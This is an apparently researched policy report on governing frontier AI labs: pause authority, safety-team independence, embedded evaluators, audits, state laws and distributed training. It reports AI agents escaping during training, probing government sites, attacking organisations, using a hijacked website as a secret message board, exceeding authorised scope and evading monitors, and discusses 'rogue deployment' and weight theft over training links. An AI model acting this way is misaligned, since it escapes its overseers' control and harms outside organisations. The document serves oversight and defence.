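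A company setting up a safety department can write down who may pause a training run, who takes over when that person is asleep and who may restart it. Any one of several people should be able to stop the work. Carlucci and colleagues describe how even a correct decision to shut a model down can come too late if it has to go through a slow approval process. A restart should need the department's agreement, because otherwise a research leader could undo a pause within minutes.

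They also describe a gradual failure in which, over months, staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that have never caught anything and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable by itself, but they all weaken the safeguards because the same pressures cause them. The department could give every exception an expiry date and count how many are in force, since a count that only rises is a warning sign.

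### Nuclear advisors and biosafety committees

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water while coolant was escaping through a stuck valve. About half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required American plants to have a shift technical advisor, someone with a technical education and training in how reactors behave in accidents. The advisor helps diagnose the problem without having to operate the controls, while the shift supervisor remains in command.

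An AI facility could use someone like this at the alarm desk, with no responsibility for keeping the training run on schedule. But the nuclear advisor relies on well-understood physics and practice in simulators, and no comparable theory predicts what a half-trained model will do. A model might also try to mislead the people watching it, which a reactor can't do. The nuclear advisor only needs to advise because automatic systems can shut down a reactor in seconds and its operators also have the authority to do so. In 1985 the commission allowed a senior operator to double as the advisor. An AI company that combined the roles to save a salary would lose the advisor's independent judgement.

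Institutional biosafety committees are a closer model for approval before a run. American institutions that receive federal health research money for work with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined in the laboratory) must have one. Each committee has at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Scientists can't take part in approving their own projects, and many of the riskier experiments can't begin until the committee approves them.

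The two outside members would be valuable at an AI company, though they would need clearances to see anything useful. The approval is harder to copy. A biosafety committee usually knows which organism the scientists will use and can look up the precautions for it, whereas a safety department has to approve a model before anyone knows what it will be able to do, and the model keeps changing afterwards. The department's approval should therefore last only until the next checkpoint test.

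## Keeping the safety department independent: the record so far and outside checks

Unlike a biosafety committee, an AI company's safety department has no outside members. All its staff work for the company, so its written power to stop a run may be worth little on the day it needs to use it. The objection has three premises:

1. The company pays the department, appoints its head and can close it.
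2. Stopping costs the company money and may cost it its lead over competitors.
3. In a closed facility, outsiders can't see when executives overrule a warning.

If all three hold, the department will tend to give way when a stop is most expensive, and nobody outside will find out. This can happen even when the staff are honest, simply because the most stubborn ones leave.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

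In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the 20 per cent.

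The Superalignment team did research and had no power to stop a training run, so this was not a case of executives overruling a veto. It does show that a company can weaken a safety team without ever arguing with its conclusions. The promise would also have lost value even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered a share of the computing power of 2023. If the company's total had tripled every year (an invented rate), the team's share two years later would have been:

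20 per cent ÷ 3² ≈ 2.2 per cent

A supervisor can be independent even when it is paid by the organisations it supervises. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its income from fees on those banks, but it sets the fees and the banks can't dismiss its examiners. An AI company, by contrast, controls its safety department's budget and can dismiss its staff. It also usually pays staff partly in shares, so safety staff can lose money if there is a long delay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out equity for outside evaluators, a condition that most safety staff at AI companies probably couldn't meet.

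### What a stop costs the company

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that every new capability can help justify further funding. A stop also protects many people who will never pay the company for it. A company that considers only its own interests will stop when:

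p × s × H > C

Here p is the chance that carrying on leads to a disaster, H is the total damage, s is the share of the damage that the company would bear, and C is the cost of stopping. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose H is $300 billion, p is 1 per cent, s is 10 per cent and C is $1 billion. The expected damage is $3 billion, so society gains from stopping. The company's share is only $300 million, so it loses $700 million by stopping.

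Competition raises C. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

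A careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, which is a serious argument for the change. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause in a close race. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. The condition also puts a safety department in an awkward position. The department can show that a model is dangerous, but executives who want to continue can always say that the race is close, and the department has no special knowledge of how far ahead the company is.

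Anthropic at least made the change openly. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. Without a record of changes, an outsider can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat from the original commitment.

### The pauses of 2026

The same two companies also stopped work several times in 2026, at real cost.

| Decision | Length | What came first |
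|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold (August) | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models (September) | 11 days | An escape during training on 20 September |
| OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | No announced end | Internal tests, after two months of incidents |
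| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments and halted outside hacking tests (summer) | Several weeks for the training environments | The discovery that its models had attacked real organisations |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of new models | 6 weeks | No incident, according to the company |

OpenAI described its August decisions in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident, but which incident prompted it is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI and the Straits Times tie the pause to the escape, while AP connected it with OpenAI's disclosure that agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

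The shelved model is better evidence of a working safety process. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a planned October release because of what its own staff found, not because the model had harmed anyone. But the press and politicians were already watching closely, and a release that went wrong would have hurt the company more than usual. The summer's incidents had raised both p and s in the formula.

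Anthropic's delay to pretraining is the only stop in the table that neither followed an incident nor depended on a bad test result. It fits the slower pace that Amodei, the chief executive, was publicly calling for, so it looks more like his policy than a veto by the safety department.

Both companies announced their decisions in the company's name, and it isn't publicly clear whether safety staff demanded any of these stops or executives proposed them. The record shows that a leading developer will sometimes stop, and that someone inside each company has the authority to make that decision. There is no known case of a safety department stopping a run against the chief executive's wishes, which is the case that matters most for independence. The three people who can veto a run under OpenAI's September guidelines are all senior employees.

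The record is also biased, because a company has good reason to publicise a pause but not a warning it ignored.

### Who would notice an overruled warning

The public learned about OpenAI's July failure from Hugging Face, and only later about the warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed. According to Prothom Alo, Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials had kept quiet about another case, in which agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. The Straits Times reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, who called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim not yet tested in court.

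Most of these cases had a possible witness outside the company. An air-gapped facility should prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it would also mean there were no outside victims who might report a problem. If agents took over a cluster inside such a facility and an executive decided to continue training, the only witnesses would be employees and perhaps the model. The third premise therefore becomes stronger as containment improves, and a sealed site needs outside checks more than an ordinary laboratory does.

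Testing a finished model from outside is a poor substitute. In a June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) explained that further training might only teach a model to evade the monitors better. Ruling this out takes deep access to the company's internal systems, which an evaluator who sees the model just before release doesn't have.

### Boards and protected budgets

A board of directors is the obvious place for a safety department to appeal, since it can overrule or replace the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute showed that a board's legal power is weaker in practice if employees and investors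 side with the executive, although it was not over a particular training run.

A narrower power, such as the authority to halt a model's release, may be easier to use. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions that included a board safety committee with this authority. At a contained facility, such a committee would also need authority to halt training, because much of the danger comes before release.

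Part-time directors can see very little of a sealed site themselves, so the head of the safety department should be able to meet them without executives in the room. Only the board should be able to dismiss the head or cut the department's budget, because otherwise an executive could end a dispute with the head by replacing them.

The safety department's computing budget should be a percentage of the computing power the company currently runs, which avoids the flaw in the Superalignment promise. Internal auditors can check the department's share more easily than almost anything else in safety work, because the cluster's logs record who used which chips and for how long. However, a protected budget doesn't ensure that anyone will act on the department's results.

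### Employees who report dangers

Employees see more of a sealed facility than any visitor does. They know when someone has switched off an alarm or cut an objection from the final draft of a safety case, but they have difficulty getting that information out. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after Vox reported on them.

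Staff can legally resign in public, but doing so gives outsiders little information. Prothom Alo reports that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. His statement showed how alarmed he and his colleagues were, but it included nothing a regulator could inspect.

California's SB 53 gives employees a better way to report dangers. It forbids large developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update anyone who uses it. The law's main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They might not cover a contractor, or an engineer on the training team who sees a manager ignore an alarm.

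An anonymous channel is also hard to build at a site that records every door opening and keystroke. The security team would have to give up the ability to trace messages sent through it. It would be simpler to let any employee talk privately to an outsider who works in the building, which is one of the best reasons to have embedded evaluators.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that each leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to the proposal without waiting for other developers. Altman replied that the idea was great and that "we will do the same".

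Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, who have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI began a more limited programme in November. The programme's largest team comes from Apollo Research, which investigates whether models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) set out the terms.

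| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 people | 6 people |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | 4 months |
| Access | Roughly that of the risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
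| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but rightly argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and Apollo has to send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

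Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a manager had overruled a request to stop a run. Without other evidence, OpenAI could keep the account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined, and how this limited its conclusions. That right is valuable, but readers would learn only that something was missing. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help more.

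The other three organisations at OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and intends to test the monitors again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. According to Infobae, Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study comes closest to examining whether anyone overrules the safety staff.

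These arrangements could work in a sealed building. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had escorts on site and used company devices that never left the premises. Guards and air gaps would not have prevented their work. In three weeks they found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring and a possible way for its coding agents to bypass security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

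Publication was the weak point, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact it and not to reveal where. According to CNA, Reuters also reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the negotiations went on.

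Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a flaw in the monitors would help a model or a thief exploit it. But the most important facts can be published with little detail and without revealing methods or weights. Each month, evaluators could report how many times safety staff asked for a stop, how many times executives refused, and whether the company had denied the evaluators access to anything. If a report didn't appear, regulators would know to ask why.

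The small number of evaluators is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company, and notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The volume of transcripts supports his objection. Six evaluators each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need about 670 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for incidents. They will have to rely on software and samples, and they should choose the samples themselves.

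More outside examiners would help, though not as much as Krell implies. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 resident federal examiners in 2012, when traders in its London office lost roughly $6 billion on positions whose risks the bank had understated. Bank examiners also work for agencies that can issue orders, whereas METR and Apollo can't stop a training run, and the company they examine decides whether to invite them back.

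### Outside audits

An auditor visits at intervals and checks the company's claims against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of third-party assessment of developers' safety and security practices. Audits suit parts of the facility that change slowly, such as the shielding, the vetting files and the division of duties. They are worse at catching a bad decision made between visits, unless the company has kept a record that nobody can alter.

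Identifying a danger doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Four companies shared internal models and private information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and approved what METR could disclose. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. In May, OpenAI's agents began using their secret message board.

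Auditors can also lose their independence. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid large debts. An auditor that an AI company selects and pays could face the same temptation to overlook problems. A regulator could reduce that temptation by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the company.

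| Remedy | What it can see in a sealed facility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the board | What the department and internal auditors bring to it | Directors may give way to executives and investors |
| Protected budget | Whatever the department can test with its own chips | Nobody has to act on the results |
| Protection for employees | Daily practice, including informal pressure | Monitoring and secrecy discourage reports |
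| Embedded evaluators | Systems, records and staff, within agreed limits | No power to stop work; the company controls access |
| Outside audits | Records and equipment at the time of the visit | Decisions between visits |

The measures work best together. An employee can tell an evaluator about an overruled warning, the evaluator can find the logs that confirm it, and the board or a regulator can then act. If any of these measures is missing, the warning may have no effect.

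### The law and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety policies that also cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own policy, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. According to Lawfare, the law applies from $500 million in annual revenue, so even for the smallest company it covers, the maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Because companies can be fined for breaking their own commitments, the law also gives them a reason to promise less.

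New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same revenue threshold, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits, but only from 2028. SB 53 requires a company to describe its internal governance, but not to have a safety department that can veto a training run.

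The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 covers more of this subject but has no legal force. President Trump, who signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called it "morally binding". The companies accepted internal controls, a board committee and independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its November programme. Mowshowitz points out that the same announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access.

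In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants Congress to make some of this compulsory. His November outline includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. In another essay, summarised by The Decoder, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing an unacceptable risk, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

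Such an agency would have the power that embedded evaluators lack. For a contained facility, its authority would have to begin before a model is released, because a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without ever selling it. The agency would also need evaluators inside the site who could report to it without the company's permission.

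## One controlled site or compute spread over many

An evaluator or inspector can watch only the training that happens where they work. Developers increasingly use chips at several sites, often in buildings owned by another company, and some groups train models on scattered computers connected over the internet. Guards, vetting and a safety department work much better in some of these arrangements than in others.

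### Three kinds of distributed training

People use the word "distributed" for at least three arrangements:

- A developer rents chips in a cloud company's data centres. The whole run may still happen in one building, but the cloud company owns it and employs the guards.
- One owner trains a model across several of its sites, usually joined by dedicated optical fibre.
- Many owners, who may be strangers to one another, contribute chips over the ordinary internet.

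*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across one company's linked sites from training across many volunteers' computers. It notes that large single data centres appeal to regulators because they are easy to detect and few organisations control them. Ten linked sites are still ten very large buildings run by one company, so they would be much easier to find than a thousand volunteers.

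Renting and multi-site training often overlap, and a developer can be a tenant at several sites at once. For example, Microsoft has linked a data centre near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, and according to TechInformed the network also supports OpenAI's work.

### What the sites have to exchange

In the simplest method, called data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model. A single training step goes like this:

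1. Each site works through its share of a batch of text.
2. It calculates how every weight should change to improve the model's predictions on that text. This list of changes, the gradient, has one number for every weight.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each site applies the average to its copy, so all the copies stay identical.

Without the exchange, the company would end up with several different models, each trained on only part of the data.

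Since a gradient is as long as the list of weights, a model with 1 trillion weights needs an exchange of about 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at 2 bytes per number. If the sites do this every 10 seconds, each one has to send:

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits per second

Companies can build dedicated fibre links that fast, but ordinary connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

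### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a Google DeepMind method, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site trains alone for many steps, then calculates how its weights have changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the weights they all started from, and resume training from the result.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50. After 500 steps it is 0.56 at one site and 0.52 at the other. The average change is 0.04, so both sites restart from 0.54. In practice the method also carries over some of the change from earlier rounds, which gives much better models than plain averaging.

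According to Epoch AI, the DiLoCo training method could run for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. With 500 steps of 10 seconds each, the sites would exchange updates every 5,000 seconds, and the required connection speed between them would fall to 3.2 gigabits per second.

The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 participants and estimates a sixfold reduction in effective compute, though it calls the extrapolation naive. A company with a few large sites can probably accept the loss, but a large group of small contributors would waste most of its computing power.

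Researchers have mostly tested these methods by measuring how well the model predicts text. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that they had studied performance on practical tasks much less, especially after further training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) finds that DiLoCo reduces communication between sites but combines their work less well.

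Some later results are more reassuring. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each group of chips work at its own pace. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, one piece of the model at a time, so a slow or broken group doesn't delay the others. Models trained this way, with up to 9 billion weights, did about as well on text and image tasks as conventionally trained ones, but leading developers train much larger models.

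Sites can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record which weight it belonged to. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, the saving is:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Participants stored the changes they left out and added them to later rounds, so the information was only delayed. For a model with 1 trillion weights, an exchange would shrink from 2 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes.

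| Exchange | Speed needed | Multiple of a 1-megabit outbound cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes every 10 seconds | 1.6 terabits per second | 1.6 million |
| 2 terabytes every 5,000 seconds | 3.2 gigabits per second | 3,200 |
| 2 terabytes once a day | 185 megabits per second | 185 |
| 27 gigabytes every 5,000 seconds | 44 megabits per second | 44 |
| 27 gigabytes once a day | 2.5 megabits per second | 2.5 |

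### Why each Weight Enclave stays in one facility

A link fast enough for training is also fast enough to steal the model's weights. If a site can send a 2-terabyte update in 5,000 seconds (83 minutes), a thief who controls the link can send out 2 terabytes of weights in the same time. If hardware limited an enclave's outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second, the theft would take 185 days.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues therefore confines each Weight Enclave to a single physical facility. A company may have enclaves at several facilities, but it may not connect them directly over a network. Any transfer too large for the cap must be moved on encrypted drives. It isn't clear whether a campus of several buildings could count as one facility, which matters because the largest clusters may not fit in one building.

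A courier can easily move 2 terabytes once a day, since the data fits on a single drive, but training with daily exchanges is much harder. At 10 seconds per step, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, about 17 times as many as the 500 that worked well for DiLoCo. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might work with daily deliveries, but they call the idea speculative.

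The couriers would add the risk that a drive is lost or stolen in transit. If eight sites each sent a drive to a central site and received one back every day, a 90-day run would involve 1,440 deliveries. Encryption should protect the data on a stolen drive, as long as the key isn't stolen too. If a drive goes missing, the company should therefore halt the exchanges until it has changed its keys.

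The draft sets no figure for the cap, and a company that chose 10 megabits per second could exchange compressed updates every day without a courier. However, the updates are almost as sensitive as the weights. In the method that Lidin and colleagues used, every participant calculates the new model by subtracting the averaged updates from the old one. A thief with an early checkpoint could do the same with intercepted updates, and would have the finished model at the end of the run. A cap that is safe for research results may therefore be unsafe for compressed updates.

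Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether training across distant sites will be possible at SL5. That depends on whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a hostile state. If they can, a permanent link between two enclaves may be less dangerous than its speed suggests, because everything that leaves one guarded room arrives in another. But someone who took over the encryption devices could divert the traffic, and no cap on the link's speed would slow the theft. Keeping the ban is reasonable until independent attackers have tried hard to break such a link and failed.

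### Reinforcement learning and copies for customers

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks. A site that only generates attempts needs a recent copy of the weights and sends text back to the training site, but it doesn't need to exchange gradients. Epoch AI reports that the copy can often be two to five updates old. The largest such run it found over the internet was INTELLECT-2, which trained a model with 32 billion weights. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the model.

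This saves bandwidth but creates more copies of the model. Each site that generates attempts usually needs the whole model, so if a company uses ten sites, thieves could steal it from any of them. Serving customers also adds copies, since companies run popular models in many data centres. A developer could train a model in one highly secure enclave and then have it stolen from the least secure building that runs it.

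Under the SL5 draft, each of these copies would need its own enclave, and the text they send back could exceed the cap. Ten thousand copies, each writing 50 tokens per second, would need a total of 16 megabits per second. The enclaves couldn't reduce this by removing the model's reasoning, because the model learns partly from it.

### Power and the pull towards several sites

A single site is easier to secure, but limits on electricity supply are a growing reason to use several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites projections that training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can supply. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said some locations could readily support 1 gigawatt but that 5 would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid can take over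 55 months.

Epoch AI worked out how a company might avoid this problem. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre beside each one, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre:

- The model would have 72 trillion weights, and the sites would process a batch of text about every 5 seconds.
- Signals would need about 24 milliseconds to travel the network.
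- At 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second between neighbouring sites, a complete exchange would take under a quarter of a second.
- The run would take at most 5 days longer than the 100 days it would need at one site.
- The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

The plan has sites exchange everything at every step instead of using DiLoCo, and shows that a rich enough company can buy the bandwidth. But the estimate doesn't account for high security. If an encryption device could handle 100 gigabits per second (an assumed figure), a 6-petabit-per-second link would need 60,000 of them at each end, or 120,000 with the second manufacturer's devices that the SL5 draft requires. A 3.2-gigabit-per-second link for DiLoCo would need only one device from each manufacturer at each end. Low-communication methods could therefore be more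 useful to a secure operator than to an ordinary one, if the rules ever allow links between enclaves.

Microsoft and Epoch AI disagree about how soon developers will need several sites. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, says in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that training already takes more than one or two data centres. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) argues that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Microsoft sells data-centre capacity, so it has an interest in saying so. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power, because each long link between sites can fail and needs its own permits. It also mentions a Wyoming site that the builder says could grow to 10 gigawatts.

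A rule that confined training to one site would not have held anyone back at first. Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt site could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly six times as many as xAI used for Grok 4, the largest run Epoch knew of in 2025. But the largest runs have recently grown about fivefold each year, so they could outgrow such a site in little more than a year. Better chips and larger sites would delay this, but after that a developer bound by the rule would fall behind any competitor that wasn't.

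### The largest distributed runs so far

| Run | Where the chips were | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Several nearby data centre buildings | Not public |
| A test by Nvidia | Two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart | 340 billion weights |
| Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo | Four regions of the United States | 12 billion |
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants on the internet | 10 billion |
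| Consilience | Approved participants on the internet | 40 billion |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone on the internet with suitable chips | 72 billion |

Gemini 2.5 is the only one of these that was among the world's leading models. Google was well placed to train across sites because its largest AI data centres are close together in two regions, Ohio and the Iowa-Nebraska border, according to SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft's two linked sites are roughly 700 miles apart, but Microsoft's announcement does not mention a finished model trained across both.

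Google's long-distance test used far slower links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the four regions needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can more or less provide. The run finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with the conventional method of exchanging data. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional one.

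Lidin and colleagues claimed in March 2026 that Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind over the internet. On most of the tests they report, it came close to LLaMA-2-70B, a model that Meta released in 2023, and on a test of general knowledge it did slightly better, with 67.1 per cent against 65.6. A common rule of thumb allows 6 operations per weight for each token, which gives:

6 × 72 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

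This is about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. It shows that strangers can build a useful model together, but they were more than two years behind the companies.

### Cloud companies as guards and as informants

Many developers don't own their data centres, so a rule for contained facilities would have to cover landlords too. Renting has some advantages. The large cloud companies have spent years defending their networks against criminals and foreign states, and they can spread the cost of specialist staff over thousands of customers. A start-up that built its own site would have to develop much of that expertise from scratch.

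A cloud company can also monitor its customers. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), propose that cloud companies secure the infrastructure, keep records, check what customers are doing and enforce the rules. They think a cloud company can often tell a large training run from ordinary use, and estimate its size, without reading the customer's code or data, using information it mostly has already.

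Under Belfield's plan, some of that information would go to the government. American companies would report large data centres, frontier training runs and large jobs run by foreign customers on their clouds. Later, auditors would receive anonymised usage reports and could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to solve it in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The plan built partly on an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so a government that wanted such reports now would need a new legal basis.

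The strongest reason to rent chips from a cloud company may be that it could turn them off if a developer's executives overruled their safety department. But it would be cutting off one of its largest customers, and sometimes a company it partly owns. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A cloud company is unlikely to act against such a customer unless the law requires it to.

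Renting also means trusting the employees of two companies, the developer and the compute provider. Confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable even to the server's administrator, would protect the weights from the provider's staff. But a provider that gives its customers complete privacy can't also check the content of their work, including what a model is learning. Usage records are a reasonable compromise, since they show the size of a training run without exposing the model.

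A developer could still hide a training run by dividing it among cloud companies. Suppose the law requires a report at 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold for extra scrutiny. If a developer split a run of that size equally among four companies, each would see 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and have nothing to report. DiLoCo makes this practical because the four parts could exchange updates over fairly ordinary links. To detect this, providers would have to report to a common authority at a lower threshold, and the authority would have to add up the figures for each customer.

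The SL5 draft would remove most of the convenience of using a cloud provider. Under the draft, the network can't connect to the outside world, so the provider couldn't manage the servers remotely or move spare capacity between customers. A customer would in effect be renting a guarded building with chips in it, though that could still be quicker than building one.

### Training beyond any facility

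People who want to regulate AI through the buildings where it is trained worry about training over the internet, because it may not need a dedicated building. Belfield accepts that advances in distributed training would make his proposals much less compelling. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Erdil, a researcher, considers it almost impossible to train a leading model on a network of ordinary computers.

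Epoch AI is less confident about the technical barrier, and thinks that developers could combine existing methods to train much larger models over the internet. It doubts that they can gather enough chips. It compares their networks with two earlier ones:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4.
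- The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing.

Epoch AI guesses that the existing networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The largest training runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, four times as fast as the leading companies' runs. Even if both trends continued, the internet runs would take about five and a half years to catch up.

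But an internet run can reach a regulatory threshold long before it matches the leading developers' runs. In 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed an international ban on training models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and Covenant-72B used about half that amount. An internet run would have to be about 210 times larger than Covenant-72B to reach the common threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would take less than two years at 20-fold growth a year. Growth may well slow, but a government that sets a threshold in operations shouldn't assume that only a handful of companies can reach it.

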